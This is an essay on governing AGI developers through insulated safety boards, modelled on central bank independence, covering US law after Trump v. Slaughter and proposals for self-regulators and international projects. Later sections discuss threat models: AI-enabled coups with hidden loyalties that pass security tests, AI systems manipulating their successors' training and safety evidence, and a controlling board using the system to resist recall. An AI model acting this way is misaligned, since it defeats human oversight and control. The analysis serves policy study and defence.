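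Investors without votes can still have influence. Zinner describes contracts that let Anthropic's suppliers decide when it can draw on financing and what happens if it doesn't pay its rent, but adds that nothing shows a supplier has used these rights to pressure the company. Anthropic has about $900 billion of commitments, nearly all for computing, and $70.7 billion of that falls due in the year after September 2026. A board that wanted to delay a release for a year would have to consider who would pay those bills, whereas Fed governors don't face that question before raising rates.

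OpenAI's old board had formal power but few allies, poor information and no money of its own, and it gave way within days. Google's outside advisory council on AI ethics had no formal power. It lasted about a week in 2019, and Google closed it after employees objected to one of its members. These two failures are too different to support a general rule. The newer bodies at OpenAI and Anthropic have not publicly fought their managers over a release. They may be stronger than OpenAI's old board, or they may not have faced the same test.

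### Protecting the people who inform the board

Caputo (2024), in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, argued that developers should protect their safety teams as well as their boards. OpenAI's Preparedness Team tested models for dangerous abilities and reported to a Safety Advisory Group, which decided what to pass on to the company's leaders and the board. The chief executive appointed the group after consulting the board, which therefore relied on those appointees to tell it when to overrule the chief executive. The group's membership rotated every year, and its published rules did not protect members from dismissal. If the team found a danger and the group disagreed, the group could recommend doing nothing.

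Caputo borrowed the remedies from independent agencies, including the Fed. The board would have to approve appointments to the safety teams, the company could not freely dismiss team members, and the teams' budget would come from a fund that didn't depend on the company's growth. He accepted that this would slow decisions and take resources from useful products, and that public regulation would still be necessary.

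For-cause protection would not settle every dispute. When OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026, it alleged a breach of trust, which they deny. If they had had such protection, the dispute would have been over whether there was cause and who should decide. But private employers can promise this protection by contract. The *Slaughter* ruling doesn't prevent them from doing so, because it limits how Congress can protect officials who exercise executive power.

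In *AGI labs need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) proposed a team that would check whether a developer's risk management works. A chief risk officer tells the board how large the risks are, and the head of internal audit would tell the board how far to trust that report, for instance by warning that its method is flawed. The team would report directly to the board, and managers could not interfere with its work.

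An internal audit team would be especially useful because company directors usually work part-time. The Federal Reserve Act requires governors to devote their entire time to the job, whereas one of the two members of Anthropic's board committee on safety and risk also runs Novartis. Most large public companies have internal auditors, and EU law requires banks to have them. Schuett cites a survey of 51 experts in which 86 per cent agreed that AGI developers should have them too. In 2023, Schuett found no public sign that OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic had an internal audit team. Schuett also acknowledged that there was little empirical evidence of the benefits.

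Developers have since moved some way towards these ideas. OpenAI has its safety committee, and Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as accepting independent evaluators inside the company. It is less clear whether any developer has adopted Caputo's protections or Schuett's full design. Both would be voluntary, so managers the auditors criticised might persuade a later board to abolish them. A legislature could prevent that by requiring any AGI project, in order to operate, to have an audit team with a protected budget that reports directly to the board.

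## Proposals for a politically insulated AI board

A developer that sets up a safety board voluntarily can often weaken it later. A board established by law would be harder for the developer to undo, but politicians would have more influence over it. Lawyers, researchers and developers have proposed several ways to insulate such a board from both developers and politicians.

### A safety board inside a government project

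Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, imagines that the US government has brought AGI development into a single project under its control. An act of Congress would create a board whose main powers would be to decide whether the project could train a large model with more computing power than before, and whether staff could use a trained model for particular kinds of research.

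The technical teams would have to present a safety case at each of four checkpoints: before the main training run, after it, before anyone inside the project uses the model, and whenever they want to give the model access to more systems, data or computing power. The project could pass a checkpoint only if a supermajority of the board agreed. A simple majority would be enough for decisions that are easy to reverse, such as approving a new test. A junior engineer who saw a danger could halt training briefly, and if nobody settled the matter sooner, the board would decide whether to resume. The president could also order a halt.

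The members would be civilians with expertise in catastrophic AI risk. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that a strong record in ordinary machine learning isn't enough, citing a survey of 111 AI experts in which most had not heard of basic ideas about such risks. She would model appointments on the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees US nuclear weapons sites. The president appoints up to five members to that board with the Senate's consent, and no more than three may belong to one party. The Energy Department must respond to the board's recommendations but can reject them, so Hastings-Woodhouse would give the AGI board binding powers like those of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

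The board would judge only technical safety. Other officials would handle the system's strategic use and negotiations with rival countries. This fits Tucker's rule that insulated bodies should not make big choices about values or political power. But the board would also set the acceptable level of risk, which is a big choice about values. Hastings-Woodhouse admits that fear of a rival could affect how much risk the board's members accept.

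The plan covers how members would be chosen but has no rule on dismissal. That omission became more serious in June 2026, when the Supreme Court decided *Slaughter*. A board with binding power over a government project would almost certainly exercise executive power, so the president could probably dismiss its members at will. Trump had already dismissed Christopher Hanson from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission this way in June 2025.

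### Why a federal commission would answer to the president

In 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed that an "independent oversight body" should license developers of advanced AI. *How Trump v. Slaughter Strengthens the Case for Third-Party AI Regulation* (Wilf-Townsend, 2026) reports that industry leaders repeatedly endorsed the idea before Congress. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president could probably dismiss such a body's members at will, and the exception for the Fed might not cover a body that licenses AI developers.

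In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis applies the point to every federal regulator then under discussion. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted a new cabinet agency, and Senate Majority Leader John Thune wanted an office that could block a model's release. The head of either would work for the president. Trump had posted that week that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT".

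### Two government actions against Anthropic

Wilf-Townsend argues that the events of 2026 made political insulation more valuable just as the Supreme Court removed the usual way of getting it. He relies on two disputes between Anthropic and the Trump administration.

The first began when Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon refused any restrictions. In late February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for foreign entities. He also announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic".

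Courts have disagreed about the designation. A federal court blocked the government's measures, and in August a court in California found that a designation under one law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September an appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November. An insulated board that could restrict a model the military relied on might face the same argument.

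The other dispute concerned the release of a model. In early June Trump issued an executive order that asked developers to give the government up to 30 days to assess advanced models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*). Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, after briefing the government and giving a limited group access over the previous two months. Three days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company to suspend access for all foreign nationals worldwide, which in practice meant cutting off all its users. Anthropic said the order did not explain the security concern in any detail.

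A large group of cybersecurity experts objected within days that the order hampered people defending computer systems. Adam Thierer, a fellow at a libertarian think tank, said the administration's priority now seemed to be "taking down Anthropic" (R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026)). But OpenAI also had to make significant changes to its Sol model at the government's request, so hostility to one company can't be the whole explanation. The government lifted its restrictions on both companies after informal negotiations.

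Wilf-Townsend accepts that the government had reason to worry about tools that help people attack computers. His more persuasive complaint, about procedure, is that the government published no standard that Fable 5 had failed, so the public had to choose between trusting secret evidence and trusting a reply from a company with money at stake.

The two disputes also show that political pressure on an AI board could push for either more or less caution. The Pentagon wanted fewer limits on Anthropic's models, while the Commerce Department wanted to restrict access to them. Nixon, by contrast, wanted only cheaper credit from the Federal Reserve. Insulation would not by itself make an AI board more cautious, because it would also block some pressure for caution.

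### A FINRA for AI

The main alternative to a federal commission is a self-regulatory organisation, a private, industry-funded body that writes and enforces rules under government supervision. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) does this for US securities brokers under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The president can dismiss the SEC's members but has no power over FINRA's board.

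In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a similar body for AI in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. At first, companies would voluntarily submit their most advanced models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The body would eventually write tests that developers had not seen, and it could coordinate a slowdown among developers.

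Sam Altman and Elon Musk both called the plan thoughtful, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, preferred a federal agency that could block a model from its first day, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a plan for an AI regulator that would report to the SEC (Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026)). The White House had not decided who would pay for it or what it would test. By August officials were circulating a draft executive order, but The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reported that progress had stopped. Hassabis had hoped the body would be working before the end of the year.

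Congress has turned to government regulators instead. Senators spent September negotiating a bill that would let the government block unsafe models, but the talks had stalled by the end of the month (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). In early December, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*) counted three serious bills: SAFE AI, MONITOR and FRONTIER. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The Commerce Department also issued the Fable 5 order, and the president can dismiss its secretary at will.

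### How independent would the self-regulator be?

*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) proposes ways to insulate an AI board from politicians and companies. Members would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them. Independent members would outnumber industry members by two or three, much as FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from industry. A levy on companies that supply computing power would fund the organization, so no single developer could threaten its budget. It could pay engineers around $1 million a year, which Congress would not let a federal agency do.

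The government would still have considerable power over the body through the agency that supervised it. The supervisor would approve its rules and budget, could veto new board members, and could write a rule itself if the body failed to produce an adequate one. A president who disliked strict safety rules could tell the supervisor to reject them. Thomas would limit this by requiring the supervisor to give reasons and letting courts review disputes. The Fed needs nobody's approval to change an interest rate, so even a well-designed AI self-regulator would be less independent than a central bank.

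Companies could gain influence through the board's elections. Thomas proposes seating an independent member only if majorities of both the industry members and the sitting independent members agree. On a board with ten industry members, five could block any candidate by withholding their votes. Such a veto might keep out people who know nothing about AI, but also the toughest critics.

In 1996 the SEC found that FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, had failed to police dealers who coordinated the prices they quoted. Reforms then gave the public a majority on the board. FINRA has now asked the SEC to let industry representatives hold the majority, according to Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026). An AI self-regulator could also start with a public majority and lose it decades later, when few people remember the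 reason for it.

In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, former Treasury official Steele (2026) thinks self-regulatory bodies can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and more than a dozen other organisations told Senate leaders in September that the government should set binding standards itself and require independent audits.

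Who pays the auditors matters too. Wilf-Townsend cites a study by Esther Duflo and colleagues in Gujarat, India, where factories chose and paid the auditors who checked their pollution, and the auditors systematically underreported it. When the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and monitored them better, the reports became more accurate and pollution fell. In the United States, the White House's SI Force has given leading AI developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. If the developers choose and pay those auditors, they will repeat the arrangement that failed in Gujarat.

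Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy's *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* proposes separating three jobs: defining what counts as safe, building shared testing equipment and evaluating models. Under their proposal, AI companies could pay for the equipment, but no money from them should influence the definition of safety. Nguyen and colleagues also doubt that the public would trust a body that measured only the dangers companies and security agencies fear and ignored jobs, privacy and inequality. Adding those subjects could increase public support, but it would also draw the board into the disputes about distribution that Tucker wanted to leave to elected politicians.

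### The constitutional limits on private regulators

A private board faces its own legal limits. Under the private nondelegation doctrine, a private body's rules can't bind anyone unless the government approves them. In 2022 a federal appeals court struck down the law authorizing horse racing's self-regulator because the Federal Trade Commission could not change the regulator's rules. Congress gave the commission that power within weeks. In 2024 another appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision.

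An AI regulator might have to stop a dangerous release within hours. If courts required the government to review an order to stop it first, an official who answered to the president would have to take part in the board's most urgent decisions.

More government involvement in choosing the board also risks giving the president power to dismiss its members. The SEC appoints the members of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress set up as a private nonprofit to supervise auditors. The Supreme Court nevertheless treated them as government officers in 2010 and struck down their protection from removal. Thomas suggests that a committee including political representatives could choose the first independent members of an AI board. Congress would have to make sure that this did not turn them into officers the president could dismiss.

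### An accounting board or a widely owned company

Gadinis prefers to model an AI board on the one that writes international accounting standards, which began in 1973 as a committee of the accounting profession. The SEC refused to recognise its rules until it became more independent, and in 2001 its members became full-time, gave up their ties to accounting firms and began drawing salaries from a separate foundation. Since 2009 a group of securities regulators has been able to veto appointments but not standards. More than 140 jurisdictions now require companies to use its standards. An AI board would write safety standards, and independent auditors would check whether developers met them.

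Regulators would have much less control over this board than over Thomas's, but governments could still pressure it. In October 2008, during the financial crisis, the European Union threatened to exempt its banks from a rule on reporting losses. The accounting board changed the rule within days and skipped its usual consultation. Like Burns, its members had formal protection, but politicians could still create serious problems for them if they refused. Accounting standards also bind companies only because governments require their use, so a president who disliked an AI standard could oppose making it compulsory.

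The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes a different arrangement, open global investment. One or more companies would build AGI under a government's rules, and people and institutions around the world could buy shares in them. Any major step would in effect need the support of both the company and its host government. A government that seized the company would also take property from investors in many countries, who could press their own governments to object.

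But owning shares does not guarantee influence. Anthropic's founders keep a majority of the general shareholder vote no matter how many people buy shares. Even if every share carried an equal vote, people without savings would have no say, and many shareholders would want a profitable system released early. Bostrom's model could spread the income from AGI much more widely than ownership by a few private individuals would, but it gives no one a strong reason to put safety first. The host government would have to make safety the priority through regulation, and in the United States the regulators would again be officials who work for the president.

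| Design | Who chooses the members | Who could dismiss them | What a US president could still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board inside a government project | President and Senate | Probably the president, at will | Halt training, or replace the board with the Senate's help |
| Federal commission | President and Senate | President, at will | Direct its policy |
| Thomas's self-regulator | Industry and independent members | The board itself | Reject its rules, budget or new members through the supervisor |
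| Gadinis's standards board | An independent foundation, subject to a regulators' veto | The foundation | Veto members through regulators, or oppose making the standards compulsory |
| Open global investment | Shareholders | Shareholders | Regulate the company, or restrict its exports |

### What Congress can still write into law

Even if the president can dismiss board members, Congress can make dismissal less useful by requiring a fixed number of votes to approve a release. Suppose a five-member board must approve any release, and only two members support one. If approval requires only a majority of the sitting members, the president can dismiss the three opponents and the remaining two can approve the release immediately. If the law requires four votes, the president also needs the Senate to confirm two new members who support it. The law would have to forbid acting members and any release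 without the board's approval, or the president could bypass the Senate.

This rule is much better at preventing a hasty release than at preventing a politically motivated ban. A president who wanted to stop a company could empty the board and leave nobody to approve its models. The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears appeals from federal employees, did not have enough members to decide cases from January 2017 to March 2022. Congress could limit the damage by keeping existing approvals in force until the board voted to withdraw them. Limits on party membership help less, because they restrict whom a president may appoint without requiring any appointment. The law did not require Trump to replace the two Democrats he dismissed from the Federal Trade Commission.

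Congress could also regulate emergency orders by requiring the government to give written reasons, let the company respond, and end each order after two weeks unless the board or a court extended it. Such a law would have to cover export controls too. Otherwise a president could use them to get around the board, because the main export control statute exempts most decisions under it from the usual rules on public comment and judicial review.

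An AI board's funding is easier to protect than its members' tenure. In 2024 the Supreme Court upheld the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's funding, which comes from the Fed's earnings instead of yearly appropriations. Congress could therefore fund an AI board through a levy on developers or computing power, and *Slaughter* does not prevent this.

A board that only inspected and reported could have stronger protection. The president cannot dismiss the head of the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, during the 15-year term. The Supreme Court ruled in 1986 that an official whom Congress can remove may not carry out the laws, so a similar AI auditor could not block a release. But it could examine the government's secret evidence and tell Congress whether an order like the one against Fable 5 was justified.

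States have more freedom because the president does not control their officials. In July, Illinois became the first state to require yearly independent audits of leading developers' safety practices, and Connecticut has created a pilot programme for independent verification. According to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), the Senate draft from September would have overridden state AI laws. None of the three December bills would override stronger state laws. A state could protect its board's members, but the board would probably lack access to classified evidence and could not run a federal AGI project.

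### Boards outside the United States

*Slaughter* is a ruling on the US Constitution, so it does not stop other countries from protecting the members of an AI board from removal. Britain could do so by ordinary statute, and the EU could adopt the ECB's rule that only a court can remove an Executive Board member. But many of the strongest developers are American. A foreign board could set conditions for selling a model in its own market, though it would have little power over how a company trained or used the model in the United States.

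A treaty could give an international board control of the project itself. Conjecture's *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* proposes a single facility with a monopoly on advanced AI. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* attributes most of the expected benefit to such a monopoly together with limits on the leading country's ability to become a dictatorship. If several governments appointed the board under a treaty, its members would not be US officers, and a US president could not simply dismiss them.

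The treaty would still depend on American cooperation. The Supreme Court held in 1957 that a treaty can't override the Constitution. If the project's computers were in the United States, American officials would also have to enforce the board's decisions there. A president could tell them not to, or could withdraw from the treaty, as Trump withdrew from a nuclear arms treaty with Russia in 2019 without a vote in Congress. The board would be better protected if the computers were in other countries, but the US government would be unlikely to accept that.

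## Where the central bank comparison fails for a dominant AGI project

Governments insulate central banks because governments themselves have trouble keeping promises about inflation. The comparison is strongest here, because AI developers have a similar problem with promises about safety.

### A safety promise that Anthropic rewrote

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause developing and releasing its models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before they reached the next level of capability, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts. It dropped that promise in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. If Anthropic is clearly ahead with a highly capable model, it will delay until it has a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe,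 but only while it believes it has a significant lead.

Anthropic (2026) explained that the old thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies took so much time that more powerful models were available before the studies ended. Governments had also moved slowly, and some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to build alone.

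According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments, and some concluded that no developer's safety promises are worth anything. Anthropic at least changed the policy openly and before the strictest requirements applied. But those requirements would have burdened it most, so it gave up the promise just before it became hard to keep. It published four more versions of the policy by July. Some changes strengthened outside checks, such as one that let Anthropic's trust approve the external reviewers, but its board still makes the final decision on every change.

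In the problem Kydland and Prescott described, the policymaker gives in to its own temptation, whereas Anthropic said it feared that developers with weaker safeguards would set the pace. A company that invests more in safety releases its models later and may lose customers and investors, as Mark points out on the Effective Altruism Forum. An insulated board at one company would face the same rivals. A dominant project could not use rivals as an excuse, but the income and power from releasing its system would still tempt it, and an insulated board could help it resist.

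Developers sometimes hold back voluntarily. In November 2026 Anthropic delayed its next model by six weeks and moved more than 100 staff to safety work, according to *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). But a company can end a voluntary delay whenever it likes. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) asked for legislation that would put outside evaluators inside AI companies and set speed limits on AI that improves itself. Such a law would also bind Anthropic's rivals, which an insulated board at one company could not do.

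### Decisions that nobody can reverse

Central banks have few instruments and can undo most of their mistakes. The ECB raised its interest rate in April and July 2011, as the euro area was heading into a recession, and had reversed both increases by December. An AGI board would decide what to train, which research to allow and who could use the system. If it published the system's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, it could never recall all the copies. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that trial and error may not work for controlling AI more powerful than people, because losing control would be irreversible.

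Central banks make irreversible decisions too. The Fed did not rescue the investment bank Lehman Brothers in September 2008, and no later rate cut could reverse its failure. An AGI board could also reverse many of its decisions by withdrawing access to a model or going back to an older one. It could use ordinary procedures for reversible decisions and stricter ones for irreversible ones.

A board would find it hard to know in advance which decisions it could reverse. Anthropic's policy warns that AI systems used widely inside a company might manipulate the training of their successors and the evidence about their own safety. A board could approve internal use as a small first step and discover only later that it could not safely reverse the decision.

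### Six weeks between meetings

The Fed and the ECB set interest rates about every six weeks, which is usually often enough because economies change slowly. AI could change much faster, as an example in Anthropic's policy illustrates. If each year developers use three times as much computing power and their methods become three times as efficient, effective computing power grows 9-fold a year. If AI then doubles the pace of progress, two years' growth happens in one year, an 81-fold increase (9 × 9).

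At the normal pace of ninefold growth a year, effective computing power would grow by a factor of about 1.3 between two meetings six weeks apart. At the doubled pace, it would grow by about 1.7. A central bank often waits around 18 months to see the full effect of a rate change, and in that time effective computing power would grow 27-fold at the normal pace and 729-fold at the doubled one.

These figures are only illustrative, but Anthropic takes the possibility seriously. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company declared in its share prospectus in November that it had met its threshold for such an acceleration, based on what it expects from future models. Anthropic's Claude models wrote more than 90 per cent of its code in September, according to *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026).

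A dominant project could slow down to give its board more time to think. With no rival close behind, the board could forbid the next step until it understood the last one. But it would need good evidence that the project was dominant, and rivals might hide how close they were. Institutions can also speed up when they have to. Hastings-Woodhouse describes a US system for urgent intelligence that, in its first year, cut the time for a warning to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Slowing down is still the better answer, because a faster warning doesn't give a board more time to think.

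### Hidden risks and disputed science

Everyone who buys food notices inflation, and bond prices show roughly how much of it investors expect. The public sees much less of the risk from an AI system. Anthropic used to have to share its complete risk reports with all staff who had regular clearance, but since July the requirement has been at least 200 employees. The public gets a version with sensitive details removed.

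Outside reviewers can fill part of this gap. Under Anthropic's policy, they see nearly everything and publish their views on the report and on the decision to leave things out. But the public can't check an expert's opinion as easily as a price. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose after it announced the November delay, so investors don't always punish caution. But share prices also reflect other things, such as revenue and lawsuits, and they are unlikely to reflect the risk that the world will end, since nobody could collect on that bet.

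The science of AI safety is also less settled than that of monetary policy. Economists argue about how far and how fast to raise interest rates, but few doubt that higher rates reduce inflation. Anthropic, as quoted by Hastings-Woodhouse, thinks the difficulty of building safe advanced AI systems could lie anywhere "from very easy to impossible". Two competent boards could therefore reach opposite decisions from the same test results.

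Congress created the Fed in 1913, long before economists understood monetary policy well, so a young science doesn't rule out an expert board. But the Fed learned much of what it knows from its failures in the Depression of the 1930s and the inflation of the 1970s, and an AGI board might not survive its first comparable mistake.

### People with no vote

A national central bank mainly affects people who can vote for the government that created it. A dominant AGI project would affect everyone in the world. If the project were American, about 96 per cent of those people would live outside the United States.

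The Fed affects foreigners too. Its high interest rates in the early 1980s made dollar debts much more expensive, and in August 1982 Mexico announced that it could not pay. But other countries have their own currencies and central banks, which give them some protection. They would have no equivalent if a single project controlled the strongest AI. A multinational board like the ECB's would give more people representation, but only through their governments, many of which are not elected.

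### Tucker's tests

Paul Tucker wrote in *Central Banking and the Rule of Law* (2020) that economic arguments are not remotely sufficient to find central banks a proper place in a democracy. Money and Banking notes that his tests for handing power to an insulated body can apply well beyond finance. The table applies these tests to a board that only judges whether an AI system is safe and to one that controls a dominant system.

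| Tucker's test | Board that only judges safety | Board that controls the system |
|---|---|---|
| The legislature can specify the goal | Partly | Fails |
| Society's preferences are stable and concern a major cost | Partly | Fails |
| Politicians would struggle to keep a commitment | Passes | Passes |
| The instruments work, and outsiders can judge them | Not yet | Not yet |
| No big choices about distribution, values or political power | Passes if the legislature sets the acceptable risk | Fails |
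| The legislature can oversee the body and the policy | Possible with its own experts | Probably fails |
| Prestige can motivate officials | Passes | Passes, but power may motivate them more |

A legislature could set deadlines for reporting incidents, but nobody can yet measure the risk of catastrophe well enough to make it a target. The lack of a measurable target also makes appointments more important. Tucker argues that a specific objective limits how far politicians can change policy by choosing the people who carry it out. If the goal were just to "keep the system safe", a president could largely set policy by choosing the board.

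The second test, that preferences be settled, is hard for an AGI project to meet. Almost everyone wants to avoid a catastrophe, but people disagree about how much risk to accept in exchange for faster medical research or a lead over a rival country. They also have no settled preferences about how the system should be used, which a board that controlled it would need.

The commitment test is the only one that both boards clearly pass, for the reasons Anthropic's changed policy illustrates. It is less certain that an AGI board's instruments are adequate. Refusing to release a model protects the public from the dangers of release, but not from a system that escapes or misbehaves inside the project. Outsiders also can't judge safety tests whose details are secret.

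A board that controlled a dominant system would fail the test on distribution and power even if its members were wise and its mandate well written. By deciding who could use the system, it would make some people rich, put others out of work and determine which armies had the best weapons. A safety board could leave those choices to elected politicians, as long as the legislature also decided how much risk was acceptable. Few legislators could oversee either board without their own technical staff, and a board that controlled the system could make itself hard to inspect. Prestige is the easiest test to pass, since people as eminent as Ben Bernanke already serve on Anthropic's trust.

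Tucker's tests count against giving the whole of a dominant system to any single body that voters can't remove. Elected politicians might misuse the system more than an insulated board would, but the tests don't imply that a president should control it alone.

### Courts and nuclear regulators

Tucker's demand for a clear goal may seem too strict, because societies insulate courts without giving them a numerical target. Instead, judges must hear both sides and publish their reasons, and higher courts can overturn their decisions. Nuclear regulators have some numerical benchmarks, but they too depend mostly on expert judgement and procedure.

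Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, describes how judges oversee government agencies through procedure, checking that the agencies considered all the evidence and gave their true reasons. An AI safety board could work under the same rules, so the lack of a numerical target isn't a decisive objection to having such a board.

The comparison is much less helpful to a board that controls the AGI system, because neither courts nor the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission could use what they oversee to stay in power. Courts are safe to insulate from political pressure partly because they are weak. Alexander Hamilton wrote in 1788 that the judiciary has "neither force nor will, but merely judgment", and depends on the executive to carry out its rulings. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses reactors that other people own and run.

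### Could a legislature take the power back?

In an essay for The Regulatory Review, Tucker distinguishes between insulation from the elected executive and insulation from the legislature. The Fed has some of both, but Congress can still rewrite the Federal Reserve Act. If Congress removed every governor, as it did in the 1930s, they could do little more than complain and sue. The Fed's only armed staff guard its buildings and people, and the banks would follow the new law.

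Taking a dominant AI system away from its board would be harder than taking a central bank away from its board. Legislators would have to notice a problem and pass a law, officials would have to enforce it, and the system would have to obey its new controllers. A board that wanted to stay could use the system to interfere with each of these steps. It could hide evidence, send messages written to persuade the voters of every wavering legislator, disable the army's communications, or threaten to cut off services that hospitals and banks depend on.

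The board wouldn't have to be sure of blocking the legislature at any one step. Suppose each of the four steps normally has a 90 per cent chance of success, independently of the others. The legislature then succeeds 66 per cent of the time (0.9⁴). If the board can lower each chance to 70 per cent, the legislature succeeds only 24 per cent of the time.

Seizing power has usually required the cooperation of many people, and some of them refuse. In August 1991 the leaders of a coup in Moscow included the Soviet defence minister and the head of the KGB, but it collapsed within three days after troops would not storm the Russian parliament. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-enabled coups* that advanced AI could remove this obstacle in three ways:

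- Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are openly loyal to them alone.
- The head of an AI project could build in a secret loyalty, so that military robots passed their security tests and later helped to carry out a coup.
- A small group could keep the best AI for itself and use its skills in strategy, hacking, persuasion and weapons design to gain power.

A reader commenting on the work adds that such a coup would make it easier for an AI with its own goals to take over, because the plotters would have to trust the AI and would have few people left to control it.

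A coup by a committee of safety experts may seem far-fetched. Davidson and colleagues worry about coups by political and military leaders and the heads of AI projects, and a board could obstruct all of them by requiring several people to approve each dangerous use. This is a good argument for having a board. But formal power over a system doesn't guarantee practical control of it, as OpenAI's directors found in 2023. A chief executive who controlled the system could ignore the board, or use its legal protections to keep the legislature from intervening.

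The legislature could also be the danger, because a president whose party held a majority could use a legal recall to take over the system. The law should therefore make it much easier to suspend the system than to transfer control of it. A simple majority could suspend it, while a transfer could also require the agreement of other bodies. A majority that wanted the system for itself would then gain little from a recall.

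Suspension would be a credible threat only if the country could manage without the system. If hospitals, the power grid and the army depended on it, legislators might prefer even a badly behaved board to a shutdown. Essential services would need a simpler backup that the board did not control.

### Handing decisions to the AI

A legislature could also lose control gradually, without anyone breaking the law. AI leaders were already arguing about this in November 2026. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent AI. Supporters of this view give the example of self-driving cars, arguing that people should drive much less once the cars are clearly safer than human drivers. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, had rejected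 any "handover" of society to AI.

In response to the report, Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he wants people to surrender their free will (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task, such as designing a cancer drug, and wrote that society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security". Sam Altman had already called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", so the leaders' stated positions are closer than the quarrel suggests.

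Amodei's distinction would be hard to apply to an AGI board. An AI that summarised safety tests for the board, drafted its decisions and advised legislators on whether to trust it would only be completing tasks, yet people who relied on it for all three would have trouble disagreeing with it. Anthropic's August risk report already includes a review by Claude of the main risk assessment. Such a review is fine as a second opinion, but it can't replace a reviewer who is independent of the system.

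Caputo suggests that AI could do much of the research behind a risk threshold while an accountable person decides whether to accept it. That protects human control only if the person could realistically reject it. The board and the legislature could check this by working without the system for a few days each year, much as banks rehearse for computer failures.

### Splitting the board's powers

Dean Ball, who heads OpenAI's strategic futures team, opened *Introducing Intelligence Age* (2026) with James Madison's doubt that "parchment barriers" can hold back people who want power. Madison proposed giving each branch of government the means and motive to resist the others. For an AGI project, one body could judge safety, another could run the system and a third could control its computing power, while elected politicians decided who received the benefits.

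If only the operators could use the strongest AI, however, the other bodies would have little more than powers on paper. Davidson and colleagues recommend sharing access to it among several institutions, which could include the legislature, the courts and outside auditors. But every extra user makes theft and misuse more likely, and if someone had built a secret loyalty into the system, all the copies would share it. They also advise governments to buy AI for critical uses from several independent suppliers, but if one project is dominant, then by definition no other supplier can offer AI as capable.

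Divided power can also lead to paralysis. In March 1933 the Chicago Reserve Bank refused to lend to its New York counterpart, which was short of gold, and within days Roosevelt had closed every bank in the country. Two years later Congress gave the Federal Reserve Board in Washington more control. An AGI project would need a default rule for when its governing bodies disagree. The safest is usually that the system gains no new powers until they agree.

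### Expiry dates and locked chips

An expiry date would end the board's powers after, say, two years unless the legislature renewed them. Both of the Fed's predecessors ended this way. For an AGI board, this vulnerability could be an advantage, since the legislature could remove the board without having to defeat it. But a board that needed a new vote every two years would be easier to pressure, as Nixon pressured Burns. Applying the expiry date only to the board's powers, and not to members' terms, would reduce that pressure but not remove it.

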